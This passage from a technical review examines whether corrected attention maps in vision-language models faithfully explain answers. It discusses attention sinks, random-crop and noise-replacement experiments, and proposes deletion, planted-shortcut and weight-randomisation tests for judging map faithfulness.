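| Random region | 89.0% | 38% | 6% |

The model got 42 questions wrong without a crop. The percentages imply that the map's crop fixed 21 of those answers and made 17 right answers wrong, while the random crop fixed 16 and made 29 wrong. The model therefore got 17 more questions right with the map's crop than with the random crop. Only five of these came from fixing more wrong answers, and the other twelve came from spoiling fewer right ones.

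A repaired answer is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a random crop repaired more than a third of the mistakes. Overall accuracy is somewhat better evidence, since the random crop lowered it. Extra image input doesn't always help, so it probably doesn't explain all the gains from contrastive attention. However, Qwen3-VL-4B had little room to improve on these questions, and a random crop might help LLaVA-1.5 more often because its input is only 336 by 336 pixels.

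A correction that makes an attention map more useful can also make it less faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model misreads a shop sign because it relied on a poster beside it. A faithful map would highlight the poster, but cropping the image to the poster wouldn't help the model read the sign. A map that highlights the sign would give a useful crop but hide the cause of the mistake.

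Zhang, Martin and colleagues also used their cleaned maps to crop images. When the model became uncertain during its reasoning, they inserted a crop of the region with the most attention. Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. But the ten models included InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks to remove, and three Gemma-4 models whose brightest token still missed the object after cleaning. These four models improved in all their combinations, with at most one exception, even though cleaning did not make their maps visibly better.

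### Replacing learned attention with noise

An experiment in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes accuracy look like even weaker evidence. When the researchers replaced learned attention scores with preset ones, performance mostly stayed the same or improved. The preset patterns included one from the image encoder's last layer, one based on the edges and brightness variation in each patch, and random noise.

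The paper's abstract describes the result in general terms, but the replacement with noise covered only selected layers and heads. Xi and colleagues ranked the heads in each chosen layer by their attention to non-visual tokens and changed those in a middle band of the ranking. The table shows scores before and after the replacement. VMC-Bench combines multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets.

| Model | Layers | Heads changed per layer | POPE | VMC-Bench | MathVista |
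|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 30% | 86.5 → 87.5 | 74.3 → 74.8 | 63.3 → 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 60% | 74.4 → 75.0 | 48.7 → 50.7 | 21.9 → 22.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 30% | 86.2 → 87.3 | 66.8 → 67.8 | 63.7 → 64.3 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the noise affected about 11 per cent of all heads. Other settings could cause severe damage. Moving the replacement to layers 2 to 7 lowered that model's VMC-Bench score to 36.3, and replacing every head in layers 21 to 27 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B lowered its score to 30.1. Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads by comparing results on VMC-Bench, so the gains on that benchmark may be slightly inflated.

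Even with these limits, the experiment weakens the case for corrections that rely on small gains as evidence. Noise raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score by 0.6 points, while Visual Attention Redistribution raised it by 1.1. If random weights can produce a gain of that size, a similar gain can't show that a correction put the attention in the right place.

The result also affects which maps are worth correcting. CARVE draws its maps from layers 20 to 25, which overlap with the layers Xi and colleagues changed in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model can apparently do without the learned weights of many heads in those layers, so a correction could make their map cleaner without making it faithful. However, individual answers can change even when the average does not, and a model may normally use these heads even if it can compensate when they are changed.

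Another result in the paper supports attention as the explanation. Xi and colleagues counted strong attention links between patches for 100 right and 100 wrong answers on POPE. The named object's patches took part in 13.1 per cent of the links when the answer was right and 4.2 per cent when it was wrong. But large objects cover more patches and are easier to recognise, so object size could explain at least part of the difference.

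### Erasing a region that carried information

A correction can make a map less faithful by removing a bright region that the model used. In Gemma-4-12B, for example, the visual sinks supply most of the attention output in their layers, and editing their keys changed the answer in 15 per cent of cases. A map without these sinks looks cleaner but hides tokens that affect the answer. It is less clear whether those tokens carry information about the picture or only a constant signal.

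The sinks that LLaVA-1.5-7B inherits from its image encoder may pose the same risk, because they can hold information about the main object.

Defenders can reply that most sinks carry little information. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that visual sinks have unusually small value vectors. When it removed these sinks from the input in one example, text sinks in the system prompt took up 5.1 of the 5.3 percentage points of attention that the visual sinks had held. This fits the results from the key edit, and correcting such sinks removes little information.

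The reply doesn't cover Gemma-4 or settle the dispute over inherited sinks. Subtraction and division also can't distinguish an empty sink from a useful one, because they compare only attention weights, not value vectors. A safer correction would first block each suspected artefact and check that the output stays the same.

### Highlighting an object the answer did not depend on

A correction can also highlight the object named in the question even when the answer came from text. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models reason about one image, then swapped it for a similar image with a different correct answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the models continue. They used 800 image pairs and 15 models.

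ERNIE-4.5-VL-Thinking answered 79.9 per cent of the questions correctly when it started with the new image, but 19.6 per cent after the image was swapped. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8 to 34.1 per cent. The models could answer questions about either image on its own, so most of their errors after the swap came from continuing their earlier text.

Shi, Yang and colleagues did not draw corrected maps, but their experiment shows how such a map could mislead. If the new image shows a triangle with a side of 7 and the model still answers from the 5 in the old image, its attention to the new image may be weak overall but slightly higher at the 7. The table shows why dividing this attention by the map for a neutral question would hide its weakness.

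| | Attention with the question | Attention with the neutral question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the image | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 4 |
| Model relies on earlier text | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 4 |

The number is equally bright in both corrected maps even though the attention differs by a factor of 100, so the total amount of attention is useful here. Shi, Yang and colleagues found that the added sentence raised attention to the image only slightly, while a separate instruction from the user raised it much more. After such an instruction, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recovered to 85.4 per cent.

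The corrected map can fairly be defended as a record of attention, since the model did attend more to the object than the neutral question would explain, but that doesn't make it a faithful explanation of the answer. Reporting the image's total share of attention next to the map would at least warn the reader when that share is small, although a large share can also go to sinks.

### Reading a map from an altered model

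Some corrections change attention while the model runs, so a map drawn afterwards describes the altered model. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the key edit changed 19 per cent of the answers. For those questions, the cleaned map can't explain the original answer, because the edited model gave a different one.

Explaining an answer with an attention map is more circular with Cross-Layer Visual Anchors, which multiplies attention to selected patches by 15. A map taken from the corrected layers will mostly show which patches the correction selected, whether or not they were the right ones.

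Training can also make results harder to interpret, because it can change a model's text as well as its attention. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* trained models to attend to the objects they mention in their reasoning. Attention and text agreed better afterwards, mainly because the models wrote shorter steps that referred to larger regions. Attention to the mentioned regions also increased when the researchers held the text constant, so the training affected both.

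In Qwen3-VL-8B, the key edit preserved 99 per cent of the answers and barely changed the probabilities, so the cleaned map can reasonably be used to explain the original model. Redistribution, which forces the freed attention onto the image, disturbed the output more. A correction can therefore be judged partly by how little it changes the output.

The other reply is that altered attention may be a better guide to the altered model. *NAS-PO* (2026) trained a model's use of visual attention and compared how often its answer changed after removing either the most-attended or the least-attended 15 per cent of patches. The two rates differed by 0.31, against 0.13 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Random patches would have been a stricter comparison than the least-attended ones, many of which may be blank. The result also concerns a retrained model, so it can't show that a training-free correction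 explains the original model better.

### A fair comparison of raw and corrected maps

A fair test would use one unaltered model and explain its original answer. It would delete equal areas of the image chosen from the raw map, from the corrected map and at random, then measure how much the probability of that answer changes. An insertion test on the same regions would help when the evidence appears twice in the image.

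The most informative patches are those where the raw and corrected maps disagree. If covering a region that only the raw map highlights changes the answer, the correction has erased something that affected the answer. If covering a region that only the corrected map highlights has no more effect than covering a random one, the correction has added something irrelevant. Blocking the corresponding tokens inside the model would be a second check, because a token can hold information from elsewhere in the image.

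A map can also look better if the random regions it is compared with exclude everything the maps selected. In *AnswerMap*'s TextVQA test, deleting such regions changed only 3.3 per cent of answers, compared with 8.2 per cent for random regions drawn from anywhere in the image.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines three kinds of test for medical models. It compares each map's overlap with the correct box to its overlap with shifted, distant and randomly sized boxes. It also uses outlines drawn by radiologists, and covers the image one patch at a time to see which patches affect the output. Every multimodal model failed at least one kind of test. Image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, which shows that the tests can be passed and makes the failures more informative.

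### Choosing questions that depend on the marked region

A deletion test is of little use for judging a map if the answer never depended on the image. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) set a good example of how to select questions in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They started with chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and asked whether there was evidence of each finding.

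They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, the answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from inside the box, and the answer stayed the same when the editor altered the area outside the box. The box therefore marks a region the answer depended on, as well as a place where a person expected the evidence to be.

Only 2.3 per cent of the original questions met all three conditions when Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered directly. Across six models, with both direct answers and written reasoning, 3,940 samples remained after the selection.

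Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing kinds of heat map and found none that reliably located the evidence. They included maps from attention heads and attention rollout, but none that were corrected for sinks or that contrasted two layers or prompts. Since the data and code are public, someone could add raw and corrected maps to the comparison.

Their scores also show why maps should be compared at equal marked areas. On one of the three datasets, gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap of the existing methods, 39.2 per cent. It marked such a large region that it covered 99.9 per cent of the correct area, but only 39.3 per cent of what it marked was correct. For attention heads, choosing a better brightness threshold raised the average overlap from 14.0 to 25.3 per cent without changing the underlying maps. A correction could likewise raise the overlap just by making a map broader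 or narrower.

The selection leaves out wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want explained. It also leaves out answers based on evidence outside the expert's box. Even a box that passes may not contain everything the model used.

### Planted shortcuts and randomised weights

Because the X-ray filter removes answers that rest on unexpected evidence, a fair test also needs cases where the true cause looks implausible. One way to create them is to train a model on images in which a small mark in the corner reveals the answer. If moving the mark to another image changes the model's answer, the model has learned the shortcut. A faithful map must then highlight the mark, even though a person would expect it to highlight the object.

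A version of this test that needs no training would take less compute. Researchers could write a misleading word on an object and keep only the images in which the word changes the model's answer and covering it restores the original one. These images would be a hard test for dividing by the attention map from a neutral question, because a model asked to describe the image may also attend to the word, and the division would then remove the real cause of the answer. Subtracting an earlier layer's map could fail in the same way if that map already highlights the word.

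Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heat maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same map, which resembled the output of an edge detector.

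For a multimodal model, it would make sense to randomise the language model first and leave the image encoder intact. If the corrected map still highlights the object, the highlight comes from the encoder or the correction's own processing rather than from how the language model produced its answer. The pattern that Xi and colleagues computed from edges and brightness would fail this check because it doesn't depend on the model's weights.

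*AnswerMap* applied a related control to its own maps, changing the image instead of the weights. It kept the point the model had given for the original image but drew the map from a blank or unrelated image. The pointing score fell from 0.824 to 0.500 for the blank image and 0.475 for the unrelated one, both at chance level. A corrected attention map's score should also fall to chance in this control. If it stays above chance, a bias such as one towards the middle of the image is probably raising it.
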